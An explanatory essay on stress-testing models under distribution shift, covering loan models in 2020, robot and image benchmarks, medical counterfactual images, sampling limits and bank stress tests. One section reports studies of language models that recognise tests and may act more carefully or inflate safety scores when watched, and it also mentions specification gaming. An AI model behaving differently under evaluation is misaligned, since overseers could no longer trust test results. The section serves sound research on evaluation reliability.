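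The new emulator also ran for 1,000 simulated years in each of four stable climates. Three runs stayed stable. In the fourth, the water vapour in the stratosphere dropped to almost nothing in year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years, with no change in conditions to explain it. The cause is still unknown. The new emulator's 70-year runs with rising carbon dioxide also contained sudden shifts in the stratosphere, though these were less extreme than ACE2-SOM's.

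### What happened to borrowers in 2020

A real change usually has several of these complications at once. It may happen suddenly and then partly reverse. It affects some groups much more than others and moves several variables together, sometimes in new combinations. People and institutions also respond to it, which can change the outcome the model is meant to predict.

The first year of the pandemic had all of these. Unemployment in the United States rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to almost 15 percent in April, and was back below 7 percent by December. Restaurants, hotels and similar businesses lost nearly half their jobs, while many office workers kept working from home at full pay. Congress sent cash to most households and let people with federally backed mortgages postpone their payments. The share of credit-card debt that was overdue fell.

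A loan model that had learned from earlier recessions that defaults rise with unemployment would have wrongly predicted a rise in defaults in 2020. A stress test built from those recessions would have made the same mistake. Suppose a bank had tested its model in 2019 by raising unemployment steadily to 15 percent over two years, with the same rise in every industry and no government aid. The test would have had the right peak unemployment rate, but the wrong timing and the wrong borrowers in difficulty, and it would have shown defaults rising when they actually fell.

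The meaning of default records changed too. If a borrower was up to date before a lender agreed to postpone payments, the lender generally had to keep reporting the borrower as up to date. Some of those borrowers were in serious difficulty, but a model trained on 2020 data would have counted them as reliable. Anyone who uses that year in a replay test has to decide whether to treat these loans as good, bad or unknown.

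### Before the run or during it

For an agent, it also matters whether a change happens before the task starts or during it. If someone moves a basket before a robot begins, the robot faces an unfamiliar scene that stays the same while it works. If someone moves the basket while the robot is reaching for it, the robot has to notice that its plan no longer works and make another.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests the two situations separately, with 17 programs that control a simulated robot arm. It has 22 "static" shifts, which the tester fixes before the run, and 20 "runtime" shifts, which a trigger starts during the run. Without any shift, the programs completed between 64 and 99 percent of their attempts at eight household-style tasks.

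Success fell by an average of 32 points under the static shifts and 26.5 points under the runtime shifts. The two sets contain different changes, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that changes during a run are easier. Most programs scored zero or close to it on one of the static shifts, which made the average drop for that set larger.

Matched pairs give a better comparison. In these pairs, a change during the run can be harder or easier to handle than the same kind of change made before it, so a tester can't use one result to predict the other. LingBot-VA, one of the strongest programs, succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs when the place where it had to put the object was changed before the run, but in only 29.2 percent when that place moved during the run. When the camera view changed instead, it succeeded in only 6.3 percent of runs if the change came before the run and 60.8 percent if it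 came during the run. A likely reason is that the robot had finished part of the task before the view changed, though the change may also have been milder or shorter.

A change during the run also gives the system a chance to react. The researchers made five of the programs pause after a runtime shift. For four of them, success rose by 19 to 28 points, to within about 4 points of their undisturbed level. The fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, lost almost 16 points. Some of the disturbances may have passed while the robot waited, but waiting would not correct a camera installed at the wrong angle before the run.

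### Changing one thing at a time

One argument for simple shifts is that they change only one thing, so any change in the result has a known cause. If a loan model fails in a replay of 2020, the tester won't know whether the jump, the uneven job losses or the payment holidays caused the failure.

The climate experiments support this reply. Ocean temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together in the recent record, so an emulator could match that record for the wrong reason. Holding carbon dioxide constant while the ocean warmed exposed the mistake. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) makes a similar case for starting with mild changes. It tests an ocean emulator on the climate of about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. The orbital difference altered the winds but changed average temperatures much less than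 future warming would, so the researchers could look for weaknesses in the emulator's response before testing it on an ocean far outside its training data.

Even a parallel shift that a system is bound to pass can reveal errors in the test or in what we assume about the system. If the bank lowers every income by the same amount and the list of 100 accepted applicants changes, either the test software contains a mistake or the score isn't linear.

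But results from single changes can be combined only if the changes don't interact. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, a robot program called π0.5 succeeded in 70 percent of runs under one static shift and 92.5 percent under another. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it should have succeeded in about 65 percent of runs with both in place, but it succeeded in only 12.5 percent. Four other programs that had also done reasonably well under each shift alone succeeded in between 9 and 13 percent.

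These low scores are suspiciously alike. The benchmark has eight test tasks, and 12.5 percent is one in eight, so the programs may have solved one task nearly every time and the other seven never. That could happen if the two changes together make seven of the tasks impossible. The researchers describe six rounds of human review for the tasks with single shifts, but two shifts together can make a task impossible even when neither does alone. A person could check this by attempting the seven tasks with the same simulated arm.

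## Building realistic shifts and checking them against real change

A constructed shift can look convincing and still mislead the tester. Artificial fog, for example, may look right to a person but hardly affect a vision model that fails in real fog. Measuring changes in performance is a better test of realism. The tester scores several systems under the original conditions, under the constructed shift and under a real shift of the same kind, then checks whether scores change as much under the constructed shift as under the real one.

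Suppose three loan models lose 10, 6 and 2 points of accuracy in a real recession. In one simulated recession they lose 5, 3 and 1 points, so the simulation ranks the models correctly but shows only half the loss. In a second simulation they lose 5, 6 and 7 points, so the average loss of 6 points is right but the ranking is backwards. The first simulation would help a bank choose a model, and the second would help it judge how large a loss to prepare for.

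### Collected photographs and altered ones

The most direct way to get a realistic shift is to collect new data under different conditions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested image classifiers on seven such shifts, all made of unaltered images. One was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's test set. The method assumes that the new labels are correct and that the new images are not inherently harder than the old ones. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so a model's lower score on the new photographs reflects a weakness in the model rather than harder images.

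Collected data usually differ from the original in many ways at once, which makes it hard to find the cause of a failure. The rule for selecting the data can also distort the test. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one older network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Among models better than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A, so the collection was hard mainly for models no better than ResNet-50.

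Altering existing images is much cheaper, and most research on robustness in 2020 relied on it. Taori and colleagues asked whether models that withstand artificial changes also withstand natural ones. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and allowed for the fact that a better model usually does better everywhere. From ordinary models they estimated β(x), the accuracy on the shifted images that normally goes with an accuracy of x on the original ones. A model's "effective robustness" is what it achieves beyond that:

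ρ = shifted accuracy − β(original accuracy)

If models that score 80 percent on the original images normally score 69 percent on the new ones, a model that falls from 80 to 71 percent has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Robustness to image corruptions was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so it accounted for about 6 percent of the variation between models. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and its best result on ImageNetV2 reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

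The 0.24 comes from an average over many corruptions, and Taori and colleagues noted that some single corruptions, such as blur, predicted natural robustness better than others. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) looked at these differences more closely in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took models that label every pixel of a road scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and compared their scores on artificially altered images with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions.

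| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | Fog, night, rain and snow | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. The 0.76 correlation doesn't overturn the 2020 finding, because it compares raw scores. A generally better model will do better on both real and artificial images, which is enough to produce a correlation. In the ImageNet study, accuracy on the original photographs alone predicted raw accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The individual rows are more useful than the overall figure. Someone choosing a model for foggy roads would learn little from artificial fog, and the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter,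 so it is an odd substitute for night.

The strength of a change matters as well as its type. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses generated images that change gradually. It reports that the ranking of models can differ between mild and severe versions of the same shift, which an average over all strengths hides.

### Changing the scanner and keeping the patient

A counterfactual alteration changes one attribute of a case and is meant to keep everything else the same. For example, it might show how a patient's X-ray would look if it had been taken on another machine. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked this method against real changes in scanner and patient group.

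They first trained a generative model on images labeled with the type of scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. To alter an image, the model encodes it as a set of numbers, replaces the scanner or sex label, and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. The method assumes that the numbers capture the patient's anatomy and the label captures only what the scanner or sex adds to the image. It can fail if the model doesn't separate the two. For example, if one scanner stood in a ward with sicker patients, changing the label to that scanner might also add signs of illness.

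Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, or from patients of one recorded sex. They tested the classifiers on real images from the other group and on altered images that imitated it. For mammography, they trained classifiers to grade breast density in images from one type of scanner and tested them on images from three others. The researchers used three network designs, each trained from three random starts. They matched the real test groups by diagnosis and, for X-rays, by age, so that differences in the share of sick patients couldn't explain a change in score. For comparison, they also applied five standard corruptions, such as blur and higher contrast, at a fixed strength.

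When the recorded sex changed, the altered images predicted the direction of the real change in performance in 15 of 18 cases (83 percent). The predicted direction was correct in every case for the X-ray scanners and for sex and scanner together, and in 96 percent of cases for the mammography scanners. The table shows the average error in the size of the predicted change, in points on a 100-point scale.

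| Real change | Altered images | Best standard corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex, two directions | 1.3 and 1.1 | 1.8 and 1.7 |
| X-ray scanner, Philips test | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| X-ray scanner, IDC test | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Sex and scanner together, four combinations | 0.3 to 3.2 | 1.1 to 8.3 |
| Mammography, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Mammography, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mammography, Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 |

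The right-hand column favours the standard corruptions because it uses the best of the five for each test, and nobody could have known in advance which one that would be. The altered images still had the smaller error in most rows. Their weakest result was on the Senograph 2000D, where their error was 3.1 points. The standard corruptions showed almost no loss there and were wrong by 3.3 to 4.0 points, so the real loss was probably about that large, and the altered images revealed little of it.

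For the X-ray scanners, the predicted and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93, but Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) was only 0.49. Real performance fell in one test and improved in the other. If the altered images had predicted that difference perfectly but ranked the nine classifiers within each test at random, τ would average 0.53, because 81 of the 153 pairs of results compare one test with the other. The altered images therefore showed which change of scanner was harmful, but apparently not which classifier would withstand it best. They ranked the classifiers better when the recorded sex changed (τ = 0.70) and when both changed (τ = 0.83).

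The generator was trained on images from every scanner and group that it later imitated, but not on the diagnoses or the patients in the test. A hospital could use the method before it has enough diagnosed cases from a new scanner, but it would first need some images from that scanner.

### One change with two possible causes

Sometimes a company can see that its data have changed but doesn't know why. Suppose 20 percent of a music service's customers are inactive. A model that predicts cancellations is right about 90 percent of active customers and 70 percent of inactive ones, so its overall accuracy is 86 percent. If the inactive share really rises to 40 percent, accuracy falls to 82 percent. If a fault instead records a quarter of the active customers as inactive, the data show the same rise, but the model now has false information about the misrecorded customers. If it is right about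 only half of them, overall accuracy falls to 78 percent.

Two common methods each assume a different one of these causes. Importance weighting counts old cases more heavily if they resemble the new ones, which imitates a change in the population. Optimal transport moves the recorded values towards the new ones but keeps the old outcomes, which imitates a fault in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested both on real data from a music service and compared the estimated F1 score with the true one. When customers' behaviour changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When a fault replaced activity records with zeros, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. When both happened together, the errors were 0.11 and 0.36, both larger than the 0.06 error from assuming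 no change.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two causes separately. They start from older cases with known outcomes. If the customer's age is missing in 60 percent of new cases, they delete it from the same share of old ones and fill the gaps the way the company's software does. They then reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only data the fault didn't affect, and score the model on these altered cases. Running the model again without the fault shows how much fixing it would improve the score.

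The researchers tested the method on 15 real datasets, to which they added faults. It generally had the smallest errors. For the music service with missing data, its average error in F1 was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. For loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change was slightly better, with an error of 2.9 points against 3.4.

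The repair estimates can also correct wrong priorities. In one week of a 12-week trial, a fault affected many customers' profiles, but repairing it would have helped little. In another week, the most valuable repair would have looked slightly harmful to a tester who ignored the change in the population.

The method assumes that someone has identified the faults, and that customers who look alike in the unaffected data still behave as they did before. A concept shift breaks the second assumption. In week 8 of the trial, the model's performance fell sharply and the method missed it. The fall was in the real data before the researchers added any faults, and it came as the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues don't know the cause.

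### Histories that never happened

A long test needs a sequence of events as well as a set of cases. One way to make many sequences from a single historical record is to cut it into blocks and join randomly chosen blocks. Within each block, unemployment, interest rates and defaults keep their original order and move together as they did in the record. Drawing single years, as Rahman and Tabassum did to estimate their uncertainty, destroys that order.

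Suppose a ten-year record is split into five two-year blocks, and its only recession fills one of them. If the tester builds new decades by drawing five blocks at random, with repeats allowed, about a third of those decades will have no recession and about a quarter will have at least two. This method could generate many different economies for EnterpriseArena, whose runs all share one disguised history.

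The method assumes that each block can follow any other and is long enough to contain the processes that matter. Two-year blocks would cut short a recession in which borrowers default only in the third year, once their savings are gone. Joining blocks also creates artificial jumps, and no simulated recession can be deeper than the one on record.

A regime-switching simulator can produce recessions of any length. The tester estimates how the economy behaves in good times and in recessions, then sets the probability of switching between them each month. If a recession has a 1.5 percent chance of starting in any month and a 7 percent chance of ending, recessions last about 14 months on average, but 7 percent of them last more than three years. Switching rates are hard to estimate reliably because most records contain few switches. If a record contains only two recessions, their true frequency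 could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the observed rate to three and a half times it.

In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes testing decision-making systems in many random worlds of this kind, including changes of regime. A system would qualify only if its estimated chance of breaking a rule and its average loss in the worst cases both stayed below fixed limits. These limits offer little protection if the generated worlds don't resemble real ones.

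### The worst mix of cases

A tester who doesn't want to guess how the population will change can search for the most damaging change within a limit. If P is the distribution of the test data, the search looks for the distribution Q that gives the highest average error, on the condition that

distance(Q, P) ≤ r

where r is how far the tester allows the data to move. Taori and colleagues describe a training method based on this idea, distributionally robust optimisation, which makes the worst such error as small as possible. A tester can run the same search on a finished model.

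In this invented example, the limit is that no group of loan applicants may more than double its share.

| Applicants | Usual share (%) | Model's error (%) | Share in the worst mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| Self-employed | 25 | 12 | 50 |
| Seasonal workers | 15 | 30 | 30 |

The average error rises from 10.5 percent with the usual mix of applicants to 16 percent with the worst mix. With this limit, the worst-mix error equals the average error over the half of applicants with the highest error, so it is a form of expected shortfall.

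The calculation assumes that the error within each group stays the same, which is doubtful in a recession. The result also depends heavily on the limit on how far the shares can move. If they can't move, the result is the ordinary average, and if they can move freely, it is the 30 percent error for seasonal workers. The tester can base the limit on the largest change in past years, but then the test won't cover anything larger. The worst mix may also be one that would never occur, such as a market with hardly any salaried applicants.

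### Borrowing from better-known risks

If a system is too new to have a record, the tester can borrow one from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a lookalike distribution. For a warehouse in which AI-driven robots will pick the goods, Perrier starts with the picking times of conventional machines and adds a small chance ε of an extreme delay:

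F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_machine(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Here F(t) is the chance that picking takes no longer than t. Experts choose ε and the size of the extreme delays, and the tester revises both as real data arrive. A simulation then links picking to other steps, such as forecasting and delivery, so that a problem in one can affect the next.

The method assumes that the new system resembles the old one in ordinary operation and that experts can judge the extremes. It can take many runs to correct a bad judgement. After 50 runs without an extreme delay, the true chance of one could still be 6 percent. If an ordinary run takes 8 hours and an extreme one takes 500, the average is about 13 hours with ε at 1 percent and 28 hours with ε at 4 percent.

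Perrier's example, a toy model with assumed numbers, shows how easily such a judgement can go wrong. The rare forecasting errors that Perrier calls large average 3.7 percent, which is smaller than the ordinary ones, which average about 8 percent in either direction. In the simulations, full automation lowers or raises the average loss depending on how the steps are linked. The average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases rises both times, but mostly because Perrier assumed that AI adds rare, severe failures.

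Experts can also write a whole sequence of events, as American supervisors did for the 2009 bank stress test. The test then covers only the events its writers thought to include.

### Changes that have not happened yet

Testers can check any of these methods only against past changes, even though they want to test for changes that haven't happened yet. For example, a simulator that reproduces the last recession may be wrong about the next one.

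The objection is weaker for changes that are new to one user but familiar elsewhere. When a hospital buys a scanner that others already use, results from those hospitals can show whether altered images predict the scanner's effect. Testers can also build the method without any data from a known change, then check whether it predicts that change's effect. A bank could develop a simulator on data up to 2019, predict how several loan models would do in 2020, and compare the predictions with the actual results. Each successful prediction gives some reason to trust the next one. The medical study was a less strict test because its generator used images from the target scanners, which it needed to reproduce their appearance.

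When a change is new to everyone, a tester can check a simulator only against the parts of the change that have happened before. For example, lenders had let customers postpone payments after hurricanes long before they did so in the pandemic. A simulator that handled those earlier cases well would have deserved more trust in 2020 than an unchecked one, but those cases would not have tested how it combined postponed payments with a sudden rise in unemployment.

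Success with past changes can also be misleading if most of them were mild. Over the 12 weeks of the music service trial, Leest and colleagues' method had a smaller average error than importance weighting, but it missed the sharp fall in week 8. To judge how a simulator will do in a crisis, a tester should look separately at its errors on the largest real changes.

### A simulator with the same blind spots

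A simulator built from the same data as the system it tests may share the system's mistakes. For example, a bank's loan records show outcomes only for applicants the bank approved. Suppose loan officers rejected applicants because of warning signs they didn't record, and these applicants would have defaulted twice as often as approved applicants with the same income and job. A model trained on the records would underestimate their risk of default. A simulator fitted to the same records would have them repay as often as the model predicts, so the model would pass however long the simulation ran.

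How much this matters depends on what information the simulator contains that the system lacks. In the medical study, each classifier was trained on one group of images, while the generator was trained on all the groups in the test. This difference allowed the altered images to expose failures. But all the training images came from the same pool of patients, so a misleading cue common to all the groups could have survived the alteration. Stammel and colleagues also warn that changing the recorded sex may change other features that are merely correlated with it.

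A simulator that shares data with the system it tests can still reveal failures that come from long runs or unusual combinations, such as an agent running out of cash, even if it reproduces the same error about rejected applicants. But it can't provide independent evidence about the facts it shares with the system. For those, the tester needs another source, such as another lender's records or the outcomes of a few randomly approved loans. Building two simulators from different sources also helps, because wherever they disagree, at least one is wrong.

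### Models that recognise a test

Even an accurate simulation can produce misleading results if a language model recognises the test and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use. The model might be more careful because it is being watched, or less careful because its actions have no real consequences.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange came from a real need. The AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. The study predates GPT-6 Astra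 and Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better.

These scores partly depend on writing style. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, which model wrote the replies explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, and every judge rated Claude's replies as more like real use. The scores also measure only what a model can do when prompted. In the middle of a task, it may never consider whether it is being tested.

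Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't reliably show how often it recognises one either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. At each model's best layer, this activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that it recognised a test. The internal signal may partly reflect the topic, since the real prompts came from everyday chats and the test prompts from a benchmark on honesty. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few mentions of testing in its experiments, and says models probably sometimes recognise a test without writing it down.

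The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous mentions of a test with more refusals and inflated safety scores, but a blatantly harmful request may prompt both a refusal and a remark about testing. The paper also cites stronger evidence from experiments in which changing the model's internal signal of test recognition changed how often it complied with harmful requests, though such a change may affect more than recognition. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which whether a model said it was in a test had little effect on what it did, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it varied independently.

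Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

In a scenario grid, an agent's ability to recognize a test distorts comparisons most when it differs between cells. A simulated crash in which half the customers leave in a week may look more like a test than an ordinary month does. If the agent becomes more careful as a result, the tester will underestimate the damage from a real crash. To check, the tester can show the finished transcripts from each cell to a fresh copy of the model and ask questions like those of Li and colleagues. If the copy identifies the crash as a test far more often than the ordinary month, recognition may explain part of the difference in scores between the two cells.

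## What a passed stress test shows

Suppose the bank runs its loan model through a whole grid of scenarios over several simulated years, and the model passes in every cell. The bank would like to conclude that the model is safe to use. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The grid covers the conditions that will occur.
2. The constructed shifts affect the model as real ones would.
3. The horizon is long enough for failures to appear.
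4. The system the bank tested is the system it will use.

If any of them is false, the model can pass the test and fail in use. The test result alone can't show that they're true, so the bank needs other evidence. Even if all four are true, the number of runs limits what a pass can show.

### Sixty runs without a failure

If a system fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 5 percent of the time gets through 60 runs without a failure only 4.6 percent of the time. A tester who sees 60 clean runs can therefore rule out failure rates above about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. In general the upper limit is

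1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 clean runs, and 0.1 percent takes 2,995. To support the EU's indicative limit for automated vehicles, one death per ten million hours, a maker would need about 30 million hours without a death. That is 1,000 vehicles driving around the clock for more than three years.

The calculation assumes that the tester examined one system. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions that each fail 5 percent of the time, gives each one 60 runs, and releases one with a clean record. There is a 61 percent chance that at least one version has a clean record by luck. Fresh runs of the chosen version would correct for this.

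The runs must also be independent, and runs through the same recession aren't. Suppose a model always fails in 30 percent of possible recessions and never in the others. Sixty runs through one recession, with different applicants each time, have a 70 percent chance of producing no failures. Sixty runs through 60 different recessions would almost certainly produce at least one.

Counting recessions is safer than counting test runs. A model that passes in one recession could still fail in up to 95 percent of them, and one that passes in three could fail in up to 63 percent. Even a model that passed in all 12 US recessions between 1948 and 2020 could fail in up to 22 percent of similar recessions.

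### Conditions outside the grid

A grid can leave out the change that comes next, as American bank stress tests did before the bank failures of 2023.

Under a framework from 2013, the Federal Reserve publishes a baseline scenario and a severe one, and projects large banks' losses and capital over nine quarters. The framework made unemployment in the severe scenario rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, or to 10 percent if that was higher, so the test was harsher when the economy was doing well. But in the severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023, short-term interest rates either stayed near zero or fell close to it, much as they had after 2008.

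The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from almost zero in early 2022 to more than 4.5 percent in February 2023. Long-term bonds lost value, and Silicon Valley Bank, which held a lot of them, failed that March. Critics faulted the stress tests for leaving out a sharp rise in rates.

A better scenario might not have saved that bank. Its first Federal Reserve stress test wasn't due until 2024, and depositors withdrew about a quarter of their money in one day, which a nine-quarter projection of capital isn't designed to capture. The criticism of the scenarios still seems right, because a severe recession with falling rates is only one kind of bad year, and no single scenario can have rates both falling and rising sharply. In the Bank of England's 2022 test, which covered five years, the policy rate rose to 6 percent.

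No grid can include every condition, but a bank can restrict its model to the conditions it has tested. If it tested the model at interest rates between 0 and 4 percent, it can hand decisions back to loan officers when rates pass 4 percent. It can do this without waiting for loan outcomes, because it can see the rate immediately. The safeguard fails only when the important change is in something nobody thought to measure.

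### How common the next crisis will be

A grid can include a recession and still leave open how much of the future will be spent in one. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies an environment that switches between a calm regime and a crisis. If a share π of the training data and a share q of future cases come from the crisis, then

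future error − average error on the training mix = (q − π) × (crisis error − calm error)

Suppose a model is wrong 10 percent of the time in calm periods and 35 percent in a crisis, and 5 percent of its training data come from a crisis. Its average error on that mix is 11.25 percent. If a quarter of future cases come from a crisis, the error will be 16.25 percent, which is 5 percentage points higher. The average error will stay the same if crisis cases make up the same share of future cases as of the training data, or if the model does equally well in calm periods and crises.

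Poudel concludes that any valid guarantee of future error must include a term for regime mismatch. Apart from allowances for sampling error, the guaranteed limit must exceed the measured error by at least |q − π| × Δ, where Δ measures how differently the two regimes can affect models of the type in use. The result assumes that there are exactly two regimes, the chance of switching depends only on the current one, and the present is calm. The guarantee covers the next period, so q is the chance that a crisis starts then. The guarantee must hold for every value of q consistent with a calm present.

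The proof is only a few lines long, and its conclusion appears too broad. By the equation above, a model with the same error in both regimes has no gap, so a guarantee for that model could be valid without the extra term. The result can hold for the worst-case model, but not for every model. The preprint has a single author, who is still seeking feedback on it.

The practical advice still holds despite this problem. A guarantee based on average error needs either an assumption about how common crises will be or a margin to cover that uncertainty. A tester who has scored the model in both normal and crisis conditions can set the margin without forecasting how often crises will occur, because no mix of the two conditions can push the average error above 35 percent. This works only if the next crisis resembles the one tested.

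Poudel also considers training data that contain no crisis. Suppose a recession brings in a new kind of borrower, who makes up 20 percent of applicants then and never applies in good times. These borrowers might all repay or all default, and no amount of data from good times can reveal which. In at least one of the two cases, the model will be wrong about at least half of them on average, which is 10 percent of all applicants in the recession. If a recession has a 1.5 percent chance of starting next month, the expected extra error for that month is 0.15 percentage points, but the bank will see no extra error until the recession starts, and then 10 points at once.

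Poudel also gives a way to calculate how much we can learn about regimes from a long record. If a recession has a 1.5 percent chance of starting and a 7 percent chance of ending in any month, 20 years of monthly data amount to only two nearly independent blocks.

Poudel's test on real data is less convincing. It uses ten share indices from 2000 to 2025 and models that predict whether an index will rise the next day. When Poudel calculated the predicted penalty from the share of crisis days that later occurred, it had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the actual gap. But the gap was calculated from the same share, so much of that agreement was built in. When the penalty was calculated from training data alone, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Poudel takes this as evidence that the timing of crises is very hard to forecast. That may be true, but the correlation may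 also be low because the forecast used the chance of a crisis starting the next day, while the gap depended on the share of crisis days over the next two years.

### From simulation to a small release

Since testers can check constructed shifts only against past changes, a simulation may be easier or harder than the real thing. AI models had planned and carried out cyberattacks in test environments, but Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, cautioned in a letter to Parliament that this alone did not show they could reliably attack well-defended targets, since other evidence suggested that they still struggled to work persistently and covertly in real conditions (Bailey, 2026). These tests may therefore have overstated the danger. A bank that tests its defences against a simulated attacker risks underestimating the danger, because a real attacker may be more persistent.

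A staged release provides evidence from real conditions while limiting harm. The bank could let its model decide 1 percent of applications, then 5, then 20, and compare the results at each stage with the simulator's predictions. If the results differ from the predictions, the bank learns that the simulator is wrong before most of its customers depend on the model.

A six-month stage in a steady economy tests a lending model only under those conditions, and it ends before most defaults on three-year loans occur. Some failures also appear only at full scale. A model that sets the interest rate on all loans might change how many borrowers default across the market, an effect that would hardly exist if it set the rate on only 1 percent of them.

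In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. They focus on catastrophes and suggest a threshold such as a 0.1 percent chance of one during the "deployment window", the period the argument covers. Extending the window requires a reassessment. They also recommend that auditors keep checking whether the argument holds and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. A developer could write a separate safety case for each stage of a release and use the results of one stage as evidence for the next.

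### After the last tested month

A system can fail for the first time after the test has ended, or on an input too rare for the test to include. Suppose one input in 100,000 makes a system misbehave badly. A test of 10,000 cases has a 90 percent chance of missing it, but a service used a million times a day will receive about ten such inputs daily. Clymer and colleagues add that users may together put more effort into getting around a system's safeguards than its evaluators did.

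One reply is to approve the model only for the length of time the test covered. A bank that has simulated three years can approve the model for three years and extend the test while the model is in use. After the first year, it can run new three-year simulations that start from its actual cash, customers and records, which the original test could only approximate.

Monitoring helps too, especially if the bank tracks reserves, such as borrowers' savings, as well as failures. It will still miss a fault that gives no early sign, like the invented model update that did no visible harm for 26 months, so the bank also needs a way to limit the damage, such as keeping enough loan officers to take over.

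### When the system changes

A system in use consists of a model, its instructions, its tools, its stored notes and the data it receives, and any of these can change after the test. In MerchantBench, changing the agent framework nearly tripled the same model's average result, so a pass with one framework is weak evidence about another. Strictly speaking, runs from before a change count only if the tester can argue that the change doesn't matter. Without that argument, if the old version had 60 clean runs and the new one has had ten, the upper limit on the new version's failure rate is 26 percent.

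Developers should retest after changes, but few can repeat a whole grid every time they reword an instruction. They could rerun the full grid after a change of model, and only the weakest cells and a random sample of the others after a small change. The random sample matters because a change can break something that used to work well. Developers could also use Lee's search for situations where the new version fails and the old one doesn't.

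Some people would object that long tests are irrelevant when models are retired after only months. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original Vending-Bench, in June 2024 and retired it 16 months later, on 28 October 2025. At that rate, a company would use about eight models in succession over the 11 years that EnterpriseArena covers.

This is a good objection to tests that take real years. By the end of a five-year live forecasting test, probably nobody would still be using the model being tested. Simulated years go by much faster. An agent in EnterpriseArena takes at most 21 steps a month, so at ten seconds per step all 11 years would take less than eight hours.

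Much of a model's work also outlasts it. If a model approves a three-year loan on its last day in service, the loan runs for three years after that. The model's notes, tools and procedures may pass to its successor, along with any errors in them. Many predictive models, including those that lenders use, also stay in service much longer than language models.

The objection does show that running one frozen model for 11 years can be the wrong test. A company that expects to replace its model every 16 months should replace it on the same schedule in the simulation, with each new model taking over the notes and accounts of the last. Developers can't include models that don't exist yet, but they can test whether a handover between existing models causes failures.

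### Testing an AI system and testing the banks

Public debate often confuses two kinds of AI stress test. A test of an AI system shows whether it works under harsh conditions, while a test of the financial system shows whether banks, markets and payments would withstand a shock, which AI might cause or make worse.

Every AI system in a market can pass its own stress test and the market can still fail. Suppose ten funds each use an agent that sells some shares whenever the price drops by 5 percent, and each fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.6 percent. A tester who examines one agent will see only that small further drop and find no problem. But if all ten sell at once, the price falls by another 6 percent, which is enough to trigger a second round of sales. A bank can also pass its stress test with a faulty loan model, because it may have enough capital to survive even if the model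 wrongly rejects thousands of people.

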